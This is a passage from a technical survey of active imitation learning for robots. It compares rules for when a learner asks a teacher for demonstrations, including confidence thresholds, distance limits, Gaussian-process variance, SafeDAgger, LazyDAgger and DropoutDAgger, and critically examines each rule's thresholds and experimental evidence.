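They compared five ways of collecting demonstrations. All five started with the same 300 demonstrations, about a minute of the teacher's driving, because a learner starting from nothing would have stopped to ask almost constantly. The counts below include these 300. The final test was a drive of 1,000 time steps on a stretch of road not used in training, and the collision rate is the percentage of those steps in which the car was touching another car.

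| Source of the demonstrations | Demonstrations | Final collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own choice | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Learner's requests, best hand-picked threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Learner's requests, one threshold per boundary | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher's corrections only | 547 | 0% |
| Full method: requests and corrections | 703 | 0% |

Excluding the 300 they shared, the learner with a single threshold made 708 requests and the one with a threshold per boundary made 204, or 71 per cent fewer. This is the main evidence for separate thresholds. If anything, the comparison favours the single threshold, because Chernova and Veloso tried several values for it and reported the best. They could hardly have picked the separate thresholds by hand, because the classifier fitted several bell curves to each action and the total number of curves varied between 9 and 41 during training.

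The difference in collision rates is weaker evidence, because it amounts to 38 time steps against 19, and one collision can last for several steps. Chernova and Veloso give one figure for each method and don't report how much it would vary if training were repeated. The only teacher was one of the two authors, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with someone who didn't know what the learner needed.

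In all three methods without corrections, the car still had a few collisions at the end, usually because it merged too close to another vehicle and touched its bumper. The two learners that could ask for help had stopped asking by then, so they made these mistakes with confidence. The teacher could remove the mistakes only by correcting them afterwards, telling the learner what it should have done in the state where it made the decision, a moment before the collision. In the full method, corrections made up 73 per cent of the last 100 demonstrations, although most of the data overall came from the learner's requests.

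The learner trained only on corrections needed 156 fewer demonstrations than the full method, which also let it request them, and reached the same final result. But it had 278 collisions during training, against 188 with the full method. The extra demonstrations mostly covered states where the learner would have chosen correctly anyway. In this experiment, avoiding each collision took between one and two additional demonstrations, which is well worth it for a real car but unnecessary in a simulator. Training on corrections alone also required the teacher to watch constantly, and Chernova and Veloso slowed the simulation from five frames a second to two so that she could keep up.

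They point out that learning from corrections alone is the same as the full method with thresholds so lax that the learner never asks. A user could therefore trade demonstrations against mistakes by making the thresholds stricter or laxer. That control is probably useful, but it also means that the automatic thresholds in the experiment were one setting among many.

### When two actions are equally good

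A robot with an obstacle straight ahead and open space on both sides can go left or right. People who demonstrate the task choose arbitrarily, so the data contain both actions for almost identical states. The classifier's confidence stays low in those states, so the robot keeps asking about a choice that doesn't matter, as also happens with Clouse's rule in a maze.

More demonstrations don't help in a region where the expert goes left half the time, because the classifier will still be wrong on about half the held-out examples there. If most of its mistakes come from this region, the average confidence of those mistakes will be close to its usual confidence there. The learner will then ask on something like half its visits, indefinitely. Chernova and Veloso consider a task learned once the requests stop, so by their criterion the learner would never finish.

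They extended the method to find regions with conflicting demonstrations and store the choice between the actions explicitly in the policy, so the robot can pick either one. However, an expert who is free to choose can produce the same data as an expert who is responding to something the robot can't see. If the expert goes left whenever a person is standing on the right, and the robot's sensors miss the person, it would be dangerous to treat left and right as interchangeable.

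### Using distance alone

A learner that considers only its distance from past examples doesn't get stuck this way. Once the expert has acted in front of the obstacle a few times, the state is familiar and the learner stops asking, even if the demonstrations disagree. Several methods in safe reinforcement learning use distance alone, mainly to keep the learner out of situations where it might do damage.

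An early example is Hailu and Sommer's 1998 robot, described in García and Fernández's survey. Its neural network starts with no neurons. In its first state, the robot calls the teacher and adds a neuron centred on that state. Each neuron covers the states within a fixed width of its centre. If a new state is further than this width from the closest neuron, the robot calls the teacher again and adds another neuron. A larger width reduces the number of requests, but it relies on the same action working across a larger region.

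Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning (PI-SRL) starts from a similar idea but lets the learner outperform its teacher. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2012) use a hand-written controller as the teacher, which is safe but far from optimal. The learner stores cases, each pairing a state with an action. If the nearest stored case is within a distance θ of the current state, the learner copies its action. Otherwise the teacher acts, and the learner stores the state and the teacher's action as a new case.

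Once the learner can do the task this way, it starts to experiment. In known states it adds a little random noise to the stored action, and it keeps the new action if the outcome is better than expected. The teacher still takes over in unknown states. The learner updates its cases only after attempts that went nearly as well as its best so far.

The threshold θ is the average distance between one state and the next while the teacher performs the task. If successive states are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 apart, θ is 0.02. A state therefore counts as known if it is within about one ordinary step of a stored case. θ was 0.01 in a car-parking task, 0.02 for balancing a pole on a cart and 0.3 for hovering a simulated helicopter. The calculation is simple, but it makes the threshold depend on the speed of the controller. If the same car reports its state twice as often, successive states are about half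 as far apart and θ is halved, although the danger hasn't changed.

In the helicopter task, asking for help in unfamiliar states worked better than storing the teacher's flights. García and Fernández first had the learner store all 600,000 cases from 100 of the teacher's flights, but it still crashed continually. They then let the learner fly and call the teacher when it strayed too far from what it knew. With at most about 50,000 cases collected this way, it scored −85,130 on average, close to the teacher's −78,036. As with DAgger, the smaller collection worked because it covered the states that the learner itself got into.

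The experimental phase is less safe. In the parking task, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0009 caused no collisions, but the car parked only slightly better than its teacher. At 0.09, the car earned about 6.1 points per trial, against the teacher's 4.75, but crashed in about 79 of 500 trials. It earned more partly because it found a shorter route on the other side of an obstacle. At 0.9, it crashed far more often and earned less.

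The user has to choose this noise level, and García and Fernández suggest starting very low and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage is too high. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real machine the user would find the limit by causing damage. PI-SRL calculates the threshold for asking automatically, but its safety depends at least as much on the noise level, which is harder to choose.

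A state close to a stored case can also be unsafe. When García and Fernández raised the random noise in the car's steering from 0.1 to 0.3, the car collided repeatedly even with no experimental noise. The method assumes that similar actions in nearby states have similar effects, but next to a wall or with unreliable steering, two almost identical states can lead to very different outcomes.

### Making the request gradual

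In PI-SRL, the learner follows its own policy until its distance from the stored cases reaches θ, then hands over completely to the teacher. Since the teacher's help may come too late, García and Fernández argue in their survey that the risk should start to rise before the learner reaches this limit. A later algorithm, Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning (PR-SRL), sets the probability of following the teacher's advice with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is close to zero near the stored cases and close to one far from them.

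A sigmoid of distance can have the form

P(advice) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(d − m)))

where m is the distance at which advice and independent action are equally likely, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. Take θ as 1, with m = 0.75 and k = 20. At a distance of 0.5, the learner takes advice less than 1 per cent of the time. At 0.75 it does so half the time, at 0.9 about 95 per cent, and at 1 about 99 per cent. Under the older rule it would have acted alone at all four distances.

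Early advice lets the teacher act while the learner is still near familiar states, but it also leads to more requests in states the learner could have handled. This kind of curve also needs two numbers, a midpoint and a steepness, while the step needed only one.

García and Fernández intend the method in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning* for tasks with reasonably smooth behaviour and a state space where straight-line distance makes sense. Making the probability of asking change gradually with distance doesn't remove that restriction. If two states on either side of a cliff edge have similar measurements, the learner will be almost equally likely to ask in both.

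### Distance from a whole dataset

The nearest example is a single point, and it may be a fluke. Kim and Pineau (2013), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Imitation Learning*, compare the current state with all the examples in a dataset instead. Their method, MMD-IL, uses a similarity function k, which is 1 for two identical states and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For a state s and a dataset of n examples, the score is

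√[ k(s, s) − (2/n) Σ k(s, s′) + (1/n²) Σ Σ k(s′, s″) ]

The first sum measures how similar the state is to the examples on average, and the double sum measures how similar the examples are to one another. Suppose a state is a single number, the examples are 0 and 1, and k(x, y) = e^(−(x − y)²/2). A state of 0.5 scores 0.20 and a state of 3 scores 1.29. If the learner asks when the score exceeds 0.5, it acts alone in the first state and asks in the second.

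Varied data can make every state look distant because the score depends on the whole dataset. If a dataset has ten very different examples, a state identical to one of them scores √(1 − 0.2 + 0.1), or about 0.95, so the learner would ask about a state the expert has already labelled.

MMD-IL trains a new policy in each round on that round's data alone. In each state, it uses the policy whose dataset is closest to that state. If even that dataset is further away than a threshold α, the learner asks the expert. If the expert's action differs from the learner's own by more than a threshold γ, the learner uses the expert's action and stores it. Otherwise, it carries out its own action. Kim and Pineau let the user set both thresholds.

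In a simulation of a car reaching and holding a target speed, MMD-IL came close to the expert's performance with about 200 demonstrations, while DAgger needed at least 800 to become nearly competitive. A higher α led to fewer requests in this simulation, as expected. A robotic wheelchair trained with MMD-IL could drive down a corridor past obstacles without help after the third round, compared with the seventh for DAgger.

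It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from asking selectively, because MMD-IL also combines several policies and lets the expert take over, and DAgger does neither in this comparison. In one wheelchair experiment, Kim and Pineau set α to zero to protect the pedestrian, so the expert gave an action at every step. That experiment tests the rule for taking over and for storing data, but not the rule for asking.

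### Drawing a border around the data

Laskey (2018), in *On and Off-Policy Deep Imitation Learning for Robotics*, objects to classifier confidence for a more general reason. A classifier's confidence depends on its training data, but a learner that acts for itself reaches different states after every round of training. Its confidence is then least reliable in the new states, where the learner most needs to know whether to ask. Nearest-neighbour distance has a different weakness, which is that a few stray examples close to each other but far from the rest make nearby states look familiar.

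Laskey's alternative, SHIV, draws a border around most of the training states and asks for labels outside it. It uses a one-class support vector machine, which learns the border from examples of a single class. In the experiments, this border was set to leave out roughly a tenth of the training states, so that isolated examples don't stretch it much. SHIV then trains a second border around the states that the current policy gets wrong and cuts these regions out of the familiar area. The learner asks for help when it is outside the first border or inside the second, so SHIV also combines a test for unfamiliar states with one for known mistakes.

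In SHIV, the robot finishes its attempt using its own policy, and the expert then labels the states that SHIV selected. This reduces the number of labels needed. Unlike in PI-SRL, the expert doesn't take over during the attempt, so SHIV doesn't prevent crashes.

Laskey tested SHIV in a driving simulator where each state was an image described by nearly 28,000 numbers. SHIV reached about the same performance as DAgger with 71 per cent fewer labels, averaged over 40 tracks. The expert was a planning program that left the track 5.4 times a lap. In a second simulation, a person used a game controller to teach a robot arm to grasp an object without knocking others off a table. SHIV needed 64 per cent fewer labels there, averaged over eight trials.

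A separate test compared SHIV with other ways of choosing when to ask. One used distance from the decision boundary, with the threshold at the average distance of the misclassified points, much like a single-boundary version of Chernova and Veloso's rule. Over 50 tracks, SHIV overlooked a smaller share of the risky states than this rule, disagreement among three classifiers, or the score from MMD-IL. It also did better than a version that used the same border but didn't cut out the regions of known mistakes. But the test counted only overlooked risky states, so a learner that asked everywhere would have had a perfect score. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method used the expert's time best.

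SHIV also has a setting that does much of the work of a threshold. This is the bandwidth, which controls how far each example's influence extends. A small bandwidth draws the border tightly around the data, and a large one lets the learner wander further before it asks. Laskey varied it in the driving simulator, with six rounds of training on each of 40 tracks:

| Bandwidth | Times the car left the track | States labelled |
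|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 4,122 |
| 50 | 5.7 | 3,864 |
| 150 | 5.9 | 1,859 |
| 200 | 6.1 | 1,524 |
| 250 | 6.3 | 1,536 |
| 350 | 13.2 | 521 |

Laskey concludes that SHIV is robust to the choice of bandwidth because performance is similar from 150 to 250. This is true of driving quality within that range, but the expert's workload varies a great deal. A bandwidth of 50 takes two and a half times as many labels as one of 200 and barely improves the driving, while at 350 the car leaves the track more than twice as often.

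Someone who didn't know the right range for the bandwidth would have to search for it. Laskey ran SHIV for three rounds with different values and compared the errors, which requires labels from the expert. The search led to a bandwidth of 200 for driving and 6 for grasping, so the result from one task would have been a poor guide to the other. Laskey lists choosing the bandwidth automatically as future work.

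## Asking when Gaussian-process variance is high

Gaussian processes depend on a setting much like SHIV's bandwidth. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a number, such as a steering angle, and gives a variance for each prediction. The variance is small near the expert's examples and grows with distance from them, so a learner can use it directly as an uncertainty score. Unlike a classifier's confidence, this score also works for continuous actions.

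### How a Gaussian process predicts

Suppose a driving program has seen the expert steer in a few states and needs a steering angle for a new one. Many smooth curves pass through the expert's examples. A Gaussian process starts with a probability distribution over curves, rules out those that disagree with the examples, and predicts the average of the rest. The variance at the new state measures how widely the remaining curves spread there.

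*Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook on the subject, gives the formal definition: a set of random variables of which any finite selection follows a joint Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to several dimensions. Here each variable is the height of the curve at one state. A function called the kernel sets how strongly the heights at two states go together. A common choice is

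k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²)

The prior variance σ² is how much the action could vary before the learner has any data. The length scale ℓ is roughly how far the state has to move before the action can change much.

For a new state x\*, and examples without noise, the prediction is

mean = k\*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

variance = k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ K⁻¹ k\*

where y lists the expert's actions, k\* lists the kernel values between the new state and each example, and K is a table of the kernel values between every pair of examples. The mean is a weighted sum of the expert's actions. The variance starts at its prior value, and the second term subtracts what the examples have settled. If the demonstrations are noisy, the designer adds a noise variance to the diagonal of K.

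### One demonstration, two length scales

With a prior variance of 1 and a single noiseless demonstration at distance 1 from the current state, K is 1 and the variance at the current state is 1 − e^(−1/ℓ²). This is 0.63 for a length scale of 1 and 0.22 for a length scale of 2, so a learner with a threshold of 0.5 asks in the first case and acts in the second, even though the state and demonstration are the same. The length scale also changes the predicted action, which is 0.61 in the first case and 0.88 in the second if the expert's action was 1.

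With a single demonstration and a threshold of 0.5, the learner asks whenever that example is more than about 0.83 length scales away. Raising the prior variance from 1 to 4 multiplies both variances by 4, to 2.53 and 0.88, so the learner asks in both cases. A variance threshold is therefore meaningful only with its kernel settings, and copying 0.5 from another project without that project's kernel is not useful.

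With several demonstrations, the variance is more informative than the distance to the nearest one. With a length scale of 1, adding a second demonstration at distance 1 on the opposite side of the current state lowers the variance from 0.63 to 0.35, and the learner acts instead of asking. A rule based only on distance to the nearest demonstration would treat the two situations alike, because that distance has not changed.

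Designers often have the program choose the kernel settings that make the observed data most probable. This removes some of the guesswork, but only once there are enough data. One demonstration at one state contains no information about the length scale, so at the start of training, when requests matter most, the variance depends on the value the designer chose.

### A robot arm that asks before it reaches

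Maeda, Ewerton and colleagues (2017), in *Active Incremental Learning of Robot Movement Primitives*, used this variance to let a robot arm decide whether it could reach for something new. A person demonstrates a reach by taking hold of the arm and moving it. The input to the model is the goal, meaning the position where the hand should end up, and the output is a whole path of N time steps. For a new goal, the robot goes through four steps:

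1. A separate Gaussian process for each time step predicts where the hand should be at that moment. Each of the three spatial directions has its own process, so a path of 100 steps needs 300 of them.
2. The robot adds up the standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) for the three directions at each time step, and averages these sums over the path.
3. If the average is below a trigger value, the robot fits a movement primitive to the predicted path and carries it out.
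4. Otherwise it asks for a demonstration of that reach, adds it to the data, retrains and returns to the first step.

The score in the second step is

u = (1/N) Σ (σ_x + σ_y + σ_z)

with the sum running over the time steps. Maeda and colleagues say they chose this form only for its simplicity.

A movement primitive is an equation of motion that acts like a damped spring pulling the hand towards the goal, with an extra force that reproduces the shape of the demonstrated path. The robot needs the spring to correct the predicted path, which usually ends slightly off target when there are few demonstrations. But the spring would also pull the hand to a goal far outside the data, along a route that was little better than a guess. The equation doesn't show when this happens, so the robot needs the Gaussian process's variance to detect it.

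Before the arm moves, the robot decides whether to ask for help. This avoids the late requests that García and Fernández worry about. But the robot judges the whole path by an average, which can hide a short stretch of high uncertainty. If the summed standard deviation is 5 cm for 90 steps and 40 cm for the other 10, the average is 8.5 cm. With a trigger of 9 cm, the robot would go ahead even if those 10 steps took the hand past a shelf.

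### Ten objects and five demonstrations

In the main experiment, the arm had to learn to reach 10 objects, including tools in a toolbox and parts on a shelf. Maeda and colleagues gave it each object's position but no information about obstacles, and set the trigger empirically at 9 cm. After a first demonstration, the robot computed the score for all 10 objects, asked for a demonstration of reaching the highest-scoring one, and retrained. It repeated this until every score was below 9 cm.

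The experiment had 10 runs, each starting from a different object. Five demonstrations were enough in every run. In one run the robot asked about two plates, a ratchet, a screwdriver and a set of hex keys. It never asked about any of the three screws, because demonstrations for neighbouring objects had already lowered their scores. When the robot picked objects at random, uncertainty fell more slowly after the third request and was still quite variable after the fifth.

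Halving the number of demonstrations saves the demonstrator work, but the evidence is limited because success was measured with the same score the robot used to choose its requests. As expected, asking about the highest score lowered the scores fastest. Maeda and colleagues don't report how often the arm reached the objects without hitting anything, or whether a path with a score of 12 cm was more likely to fail than one with a score of 6 cm. Without those results, we can't tell whether 9 cm was a good threshold for asking.

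Another experiment is closer to the usual setup, in which the learner chooses each time whether to ask or act. The arm started with six demonstrations, and a user pointed out 18 new goals with a tracked wand. The robot generated its own movement for the 11 goals where the score was below 9 cm and asked for help with the other seven. The six original paths spanned a volume of 0.036 cubic metres, and the robot's own movements spanned 0.303, about eight times as much. The increase depends on where the user pointed, but it shows that the robot was not merely repeating its demonstrations.

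### A threshold in centimetres

Maeda and colleagues applied Gaussian processes to the movement paths themselves, rather than to the internal parameters of the movement primitives as some earlier work did, so that the uncertainty would have a physical meaning. A threshold of 9 cm is easier to interpret than a classifier confidence of 335.33. The uncertainty score adds three directions together, so 9 cm corresponds to about 3 cm in each. If the model is right, the hand's proper position is within 3 cm of the prediction in any one direction about two-thirds of the time. A user who knows that the gap between two shelves is 4 cm can see that this threshold is too loose.

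The condition that the model is right matters a lot, though. Suppose the prior standard deviation is 5 cm in each direction and the only demonstration ended 10 cm from the new goal. With a length scale of 10 cm, the score is 11.9 cm and the robot asks. With a length scale of 20 cm, the score is 7.1 cm and the robot acts. Both scores are in centimetres, but at most one can be an accurate estimate of how far off the path might be. Physical units help the user decide how much error the task can tolerate, but they don't help predict the actual error.

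Maeda and colleagues say they set the threshold by hand and hoped to automate that choice, among others. In *Active Learning based on Data Uncertainty and Model Sensitivity*, Chen, Klushyn and colleagues (2018) cite the manual threshold as a difference from their own method, which teaches a similar arm. Unlike Maeda's, their score measures how abruptly a generated movement changes. Their threshold is the average score plus one standard deviation. If the scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the robot asks when a score exceeds 2.5. This threshold adapts to the data, but the designer still chooses how many standard deviations to add.

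In *SPIRIT*, Lee, Balachandran and colleagues (2026) built a remotely operated robot arm that works from a platform suspended in the air, for jobs such as closing valves on industrial pipes. A Gaussian process, with a kernel derived from a neural network, estimates the robot's uncertainty about the position of the pipes. The robot's own guidance and the operator's commands have equal weight while the total variance is below a threshold, but when it is above the threshold, the operator has full control. The threshold is an upper bound on the variance in validation data from normal working conditions.

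This rule is a sensible way to detect that something has changed, and it doesn't require guessing a threshold. Someone must still decide which conditions count as normal, and if the bound is the highest value in the recording, a single odd reading can raise it. The bound marks where the variance becomes unusual, which may not be where the robot starts to fail. The total adds variances of position and rotation, so it has no single physical unit like Maeda's centimetres. The score covers only what the robot perceives, so it would stay low if the robot saw a valve perfectly but had not learned how to turn it.

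### What the variance leaves out

The expert's actions, y, appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance, so with fixed kernel settings, the variance depends on where the expert gave demonstrations but not on what the expert did there.

Suppose a robot has an obstacle straight ahead and the expert has demonstrated in this state 10 times, with a noise variance of 0.01. The variance of the predicted action is 0.001 whether the expert steered right (+1) every time or steered right five times and left (−1) five times. The predicted action is almost exactly +1 in the first case but 0 in the second, which sends the robot straight at the obstacle with no reason to ask for help, because the variance is low.

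Gaussian-process variance therefore detects unfamiliar states but misses ambiguous ones. Chernova and Veloso's confidence test has the opposite weakness. Refitting the Gaussian process's settings to the data doesn't help it detect ambiguous states. Refitting could attribute the conflicting demonstrations to noise and raise the noise variance to 1, but the variance of the prediction in front of the obstacle would still be only 0.09. Adding the noise variance to the score would make the score high there, but a standard Gaussian process assumes the same noise everywhere, so the score would rise by 1 in every state and the robot would also ask on an empty road.

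Girgin, Pignat and colleagues (2020), in *Active Improvement of Control Policies with Bayesian Gaussian Mixture Model*, also criticize Gaussian-process regression for being unable to represent variation among demonstrations. Their own model, a mixture of Gaussians over states and actions together, separates epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty. They use only the epistemic part to choose requests.

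By that reasoning, the blind spot is partly an advantage. Unlike a learner that relies on classifier confidence, the robot doesn't keep asking for help when several actions are equally good. The danger is that it may take an average of those actions, and the variance doesn't show when this happens.

### Robot dogs and Dogged Learning

In *Learning Robot Soccer from Demonstration*, Grollman and Jenkins taught football skills to a Sony Aibo, a robot dog, with a framework called Dogged Learning. Of three controllers, the one with the highest confidence moves the robot. The teacher has 100 per cent confidence when active. The learner is a Gaussian process whose confidence comes from its variance. The third is a default controller that protects the robot and has a fixed confidence of 10 per cent. If the teacher is absent and the learner's confidence falls below 10 per cent, the default controller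 takes over and the robot requests a demonstration.

The default controller's confidence is therefore the threshold. In *Teaching Old Dogs New Tricks* (Grollman, 2010), a dissertation on the same framework, this controller outputs zeros, so the robot stops and waits. The 10 per cent comes from a rescaled variance and isn't a measured chance of being right. Lights on the robot's back show how confident it is, and the person can also step in at any time, so Dogged Learning is both robot-gated and human-gated.

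Grollman and Jenkins fixed the kernel width and the noise parameter at 0.1 for every skill. With that width and a single example, the prediction for a state 0.3 away is practically as uncertain as it would be with no data. Computation for a full Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of examples, so to keep up in real time, the robot could store only 900, or about 30 seconds of data. When the memory was full, the robot discarded the example with the lowest variance.

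The robot learned to walk, to trap a ball under its chin and to approach a ball. While it was learning to approach, it repeatedly entered unfamiliar states, its confidence fell, and the user switched the teacher, a hand-written program, back on. But the robot failed to learn to approach the ball and then trap it. Partway through the trapping motion, its sensor readings were the same as when it was looking for the ball, though the two situations required different actions. The teacher kept track of which stage of the task it was in, but the learner didn't have this information. Once Grollman and Jenkins added the stage to the learner's inputs, it learned the whole task.

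*(Machine) Learning Robot Control Policies*, a one-page summary of the project, acknowledges the assumption behind the failure, that each input has only one correct output. Grollman's dissertation replaces the single Gaussian process with a mixture of several, and the program determines their number from the data. Each process can learn a different action for the same sensor readings. The mixture produced a working policy for a goal-scoring task that the single process couldn't learn at all, although it was less effective than the teacher and needed a hand-written rule to switch between the parts.

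These experiments don't measure how well the 10 per cent threshold works, because nobody varied it or counted unnecessary requests. In the football study, one author was the only user and judged success by watching the robot. Grollman acknowledges that he did not analyse Dogged Learning rigorously. The experiments do show that a real robot can learn this way in real time, and they identify a kind of task that it can't learn this way.

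### Asking about the most uncertain point

In the experiment with 10 objects, the robot ranked the objects by uncertainty and asked about the most uncertain one, using the 9 cm threshold only to decide when to stop. Ranking is less sensitive to the settings than a threshold is. Multiplying both the prior variance and the noise variance by 4 leaves the order unchanged, though a different length scale can still alter it.

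The learner still needs a stopping rule. *Implicit Multi-Camera System Calibration Using Gaussian Processes* (2026) lists the usual ones: stop when the uncertainty falls below a chosen threshold, when it stops changing, or when a fixed data budget runs out. A budget is probably the easiest to set, because an expert can say how many demonstrations they are willing to give. The method also works only when the learner can pick its next question, as in a training session before the robot starts work. A car that meets an unfamiliar junction can't do this, because it has to decide about that junction.

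The most uncertain point may not be the best one to ask about, because it tends to be at the edge of the state space. Suppose the states run from 0 to 4, the length scale is 1 and the expert has given one demonstration, at 2. The variance is 0.98 at 0 and 4 but 0.63 at 1 and 3, so the robot asks at one of the ends. Half of what it could learn there is about states outside the range. *Active Learning of Flows from Curve Observations using Gaussian Processes* (2026) calls this tendency to sample the edges suboptimal and proposes planning each new path to reduce the variance across the whole space.

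The problem is worse when the space has no edges. Girgin and colleagues point out that Maeda's rule works for a fixed list of objects, but in a continuous space its requests would keep moving outward, since there is always somewhere further from the data. They add a term that keeps requests close to a region the designer cares about, with a weight to balance it against uncertainty. In a simulated reaching task, the entropy they used to track progress fell for about six requests and then began to rise, because the remaining uncertainty had become too spread out to localize. Their robot stops asking once uncertainty has fallen by a preset percentage, and they leave deriving that threshold from theory to future work.

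### Learning where the expert won't go

The same idea can help a robot learn what to avoid. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) assumes that the expert takes the shortest path that avoids obstacles the learner can't see. Where the path bends for no visible reason, it is probably touching the edge of an obstacle. The learner collects these points and fits a Gaussian process to a function that is positive inside the obstacle, zero at its edge and negative outside.

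To choose its next request, the learner draws several plausible versions of this function and finds the point on each version's edge where the variance is highest. It then picks a start and a goal on either side, so that the shortest path between them is likely to touch the obstacle there, and asks for a demonstration. The expert can go left one time and right the next without causing a conflict, because each path reveals a different part of the edge.

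The learner then classified random points in simulation as safe or unsafe. For a simple wheeled robot and three obstacle shapes, it classified 99.96, 100 and 99.56 per cent of them correctly, compared with 97.88, 99.12 and 94.92 per cent when starts and goals were chosen at random. For a quadcopter, the error rate was 0.8 per cent against 5.8 per cent. Most of the improvement was near the edges of the obstacles, where a robot needs accuracy.

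In these simulations, an optimisation program supplied the demonstrations and followed the shortest path exactly. A person who leaves a comfortable gap would probably make every obstacle look larger than it is. The learner has no variance threshold. Qiu and colleagues set the number of iterations in advance, normally to three. They also chose a safety margin for the start and goal (0.001 in most experiments, 0.1 for a robot arm) and a minimum probability that each is safe (0.55 in most cases, 0.3 in one).

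## Uncertainty scores for neural-network policies

Gaussian processes are slow with large datasets and work poorly on camera images, so most robot learners use neural networks. An ordinary network doesn't output a variance with its predictions, so the designer has to get an uncertainty score some other way, and every way requires extra computation, more labels or more of the expert's time.

### Why the network's own confidence is a poor guide

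A network trained to steer usually outputs an angle and no confidence at all. A network that chooses among lanes does give a probability for each lane, but the way it calculates them loses information. Its last layer produces a raw score z for each lane, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(lane i) = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between raw scores. If a policy is choosing between two lanes, scores of 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do scores of 101 and 100. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) note in *INSIGHT* that the conversion discards the raw evidence behind the choice and can make the probabilities an odd guide to reliability.

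Like the classifiers that Chernova and Veloso warn about, a network can be most confident far from its data. Suppose the difference between the two lanes' scores is 2x, where x is the car's position across the road, and the demonstrations cover positions from −1 to 1. The network gives its preferred lane a probability of 0.88 at the edge of the data and 0.99995 at x = 5, where it has never seen an example.

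### A second network that predicts mistakes

SafeDAgger leaves the driving network as it is and trains another network to predict when it will go wrong. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, first compare the driving network's steering with the expert's in states the expert has labelled. A state counts as unsafe if

(learner's steering − expert's steering)² > τ

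The second network, called the safety policy, learns to predict this label from the driving network's internal features. Its training data includes examples the driving network has not seen, because the driving network's errors on its own training data would look too small. During driving, the safety policy makes its prediction without consulting the expert. If it predicts "unsafe", the expert takes over, and the learner keeps only those states for retraining.

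Zhang and Cho argue that the safety policy, which judges the driving network, has an easier task than driving, because it might only have to tell a crowded road from an empty one. The frames it marked as unsafe did mostly show other cars or a sharp bend.

They set τ to 0.0025, which allows a steering error of 0.05, or 2.5 per cent of the full range from −1 to 1. They chose this value so that about a fifth of the initial examples would count as unsafe, but they don't explain why they wanted a fifth.

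The experiment used a racing simulator with seven training tracks, three test tracks and up to 40 other cars. The expert was a rule-based program that knew every car's position and speed, while the learner saw only a camera image. After its first demonstrations, the SafeDAgger learner trained for three more rounds, adding 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 examples. Ordinary DAgger added the same number of examples each round, picked at random from as many as 390,000. By the end, the SafeDAgger learner drove perfectly without help, and it had improved much faster than the DAgger learner.

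Even the learner trained only on the first demonstrations drove perfectly when the safety policy could call the expert. The expert drove for 7.11 per cent of the time on empty tracks and 10.81 per cent in traffic. However, a person can't take the wheel instantly as a program can. Zhang and Cho therefore trained another safety policy to predict errors one second ahead and saw a similar trend, although a second is still very short notice for someone who wasn't watching.

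### One threshold to call the expert and another to hand back control

SafeDAgger uses the same prediction to call the expert and to send the expert away. If the predicted error hovers around the threshold, control passes back and forth. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure what this costs the expert as

burden = L × (number of switches) + (number of expert actions)

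where L is the time one switch takes, counted in actions. Someone who steps in 10 times for two actions each makes 20 switches and 20 actions. Someone who steps in twice for 10 actions each makes 4 switches and the same 20 actions. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the burdens are 120 and 40.

LazyDAgger calls the expert when the predicted error reaches one threshold, but hands control back only when the error falls below a second, lower one. The gap between the two, called a hysteresis band, prevents rapid switching, as it does in a thermostat. Suppose the steering error over five steps is 6, 4, 5.5, 3 and 0.8 degrees. With a single threshold of 5 degrees, control switches four times. If the learner calls the expert at 5 degrees and takes over again below 1, control switches twice.

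LazyDAgger decides when to hand control back to the learner by comparing the learner's proposed action with the expert's, whereas SafeDAgger still relies on a prediction. LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the expert's actions so that the demonstrations cover more of the surrounding states.

Hoque and colleagues tested LazyDAgger on three simulated walking and running bodies, with a trained program as the expert. LazyDAgger made 79, 56 and 46 per cent fewer switches than SafeDAgger, and its learners performed at least as well. On the body with the 46 per cent reduction, the expert performed many more actions than under SafeDAgger, so LazyDAgger lowers the total burden there only if a switch takes longer than 7.6 actions.

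In a physical test, a person helped a two-armed robot smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric. Each method had 10 trials, and the robot didn't learn from the help.

| Method | Successes | Switches | Person's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger's rule | 2 of 10 | 53 | 34 |
| LazyDAgger's rule | 8 of 10 | 21 | 43 |

With LazyDAgger, the person performed nine more actions but made 32 fewer switches, which is a good trade if a switch takes more than about 0.28 times as much effort as an action. Both methods use the same rule for calling the person, so the difference in success comes from how long the person stayed. In five of SafeDAgger's failures, the robot ran out of time after the person's help ended too early. Both of LazyDAgger's failures and three of SafeDAgger's happened because the robot's actions differed greatly from what the person would have done,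 but it didn't ask for help. A second threshold can't fix these failures because the prediction of that difference was wrong.

### Switching off parts of the network at random

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017), in *DropoutDAgger*, object that SafeDAgger's single error threshold will be too strict far from danger or too lax near it. For example, a steering error of 0.05 is harmless in an empty lane but may be serious beside a barrier. DropoutDAgger also takes into account how sure the learner is.

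Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. DropoutDAgger keeps doing this while the robot acts. It runs the same image through the network N times, with different units switched off each time, and gets N slightly different actions. In a familiar state they tend to cluster around the expert's action, and in an unfamiliar one they scatter. The learner acts only if

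(number of the N actions within τ of the expert's action) / N ≥ p

In the main experiments, τ was 0.3 and p was 0.6. If 7 out of 10 actions fall within 0.3 of the expert's, the learner carries out their average. If only 5 do, the expert acts, even if the average matches the expert's action exactly.

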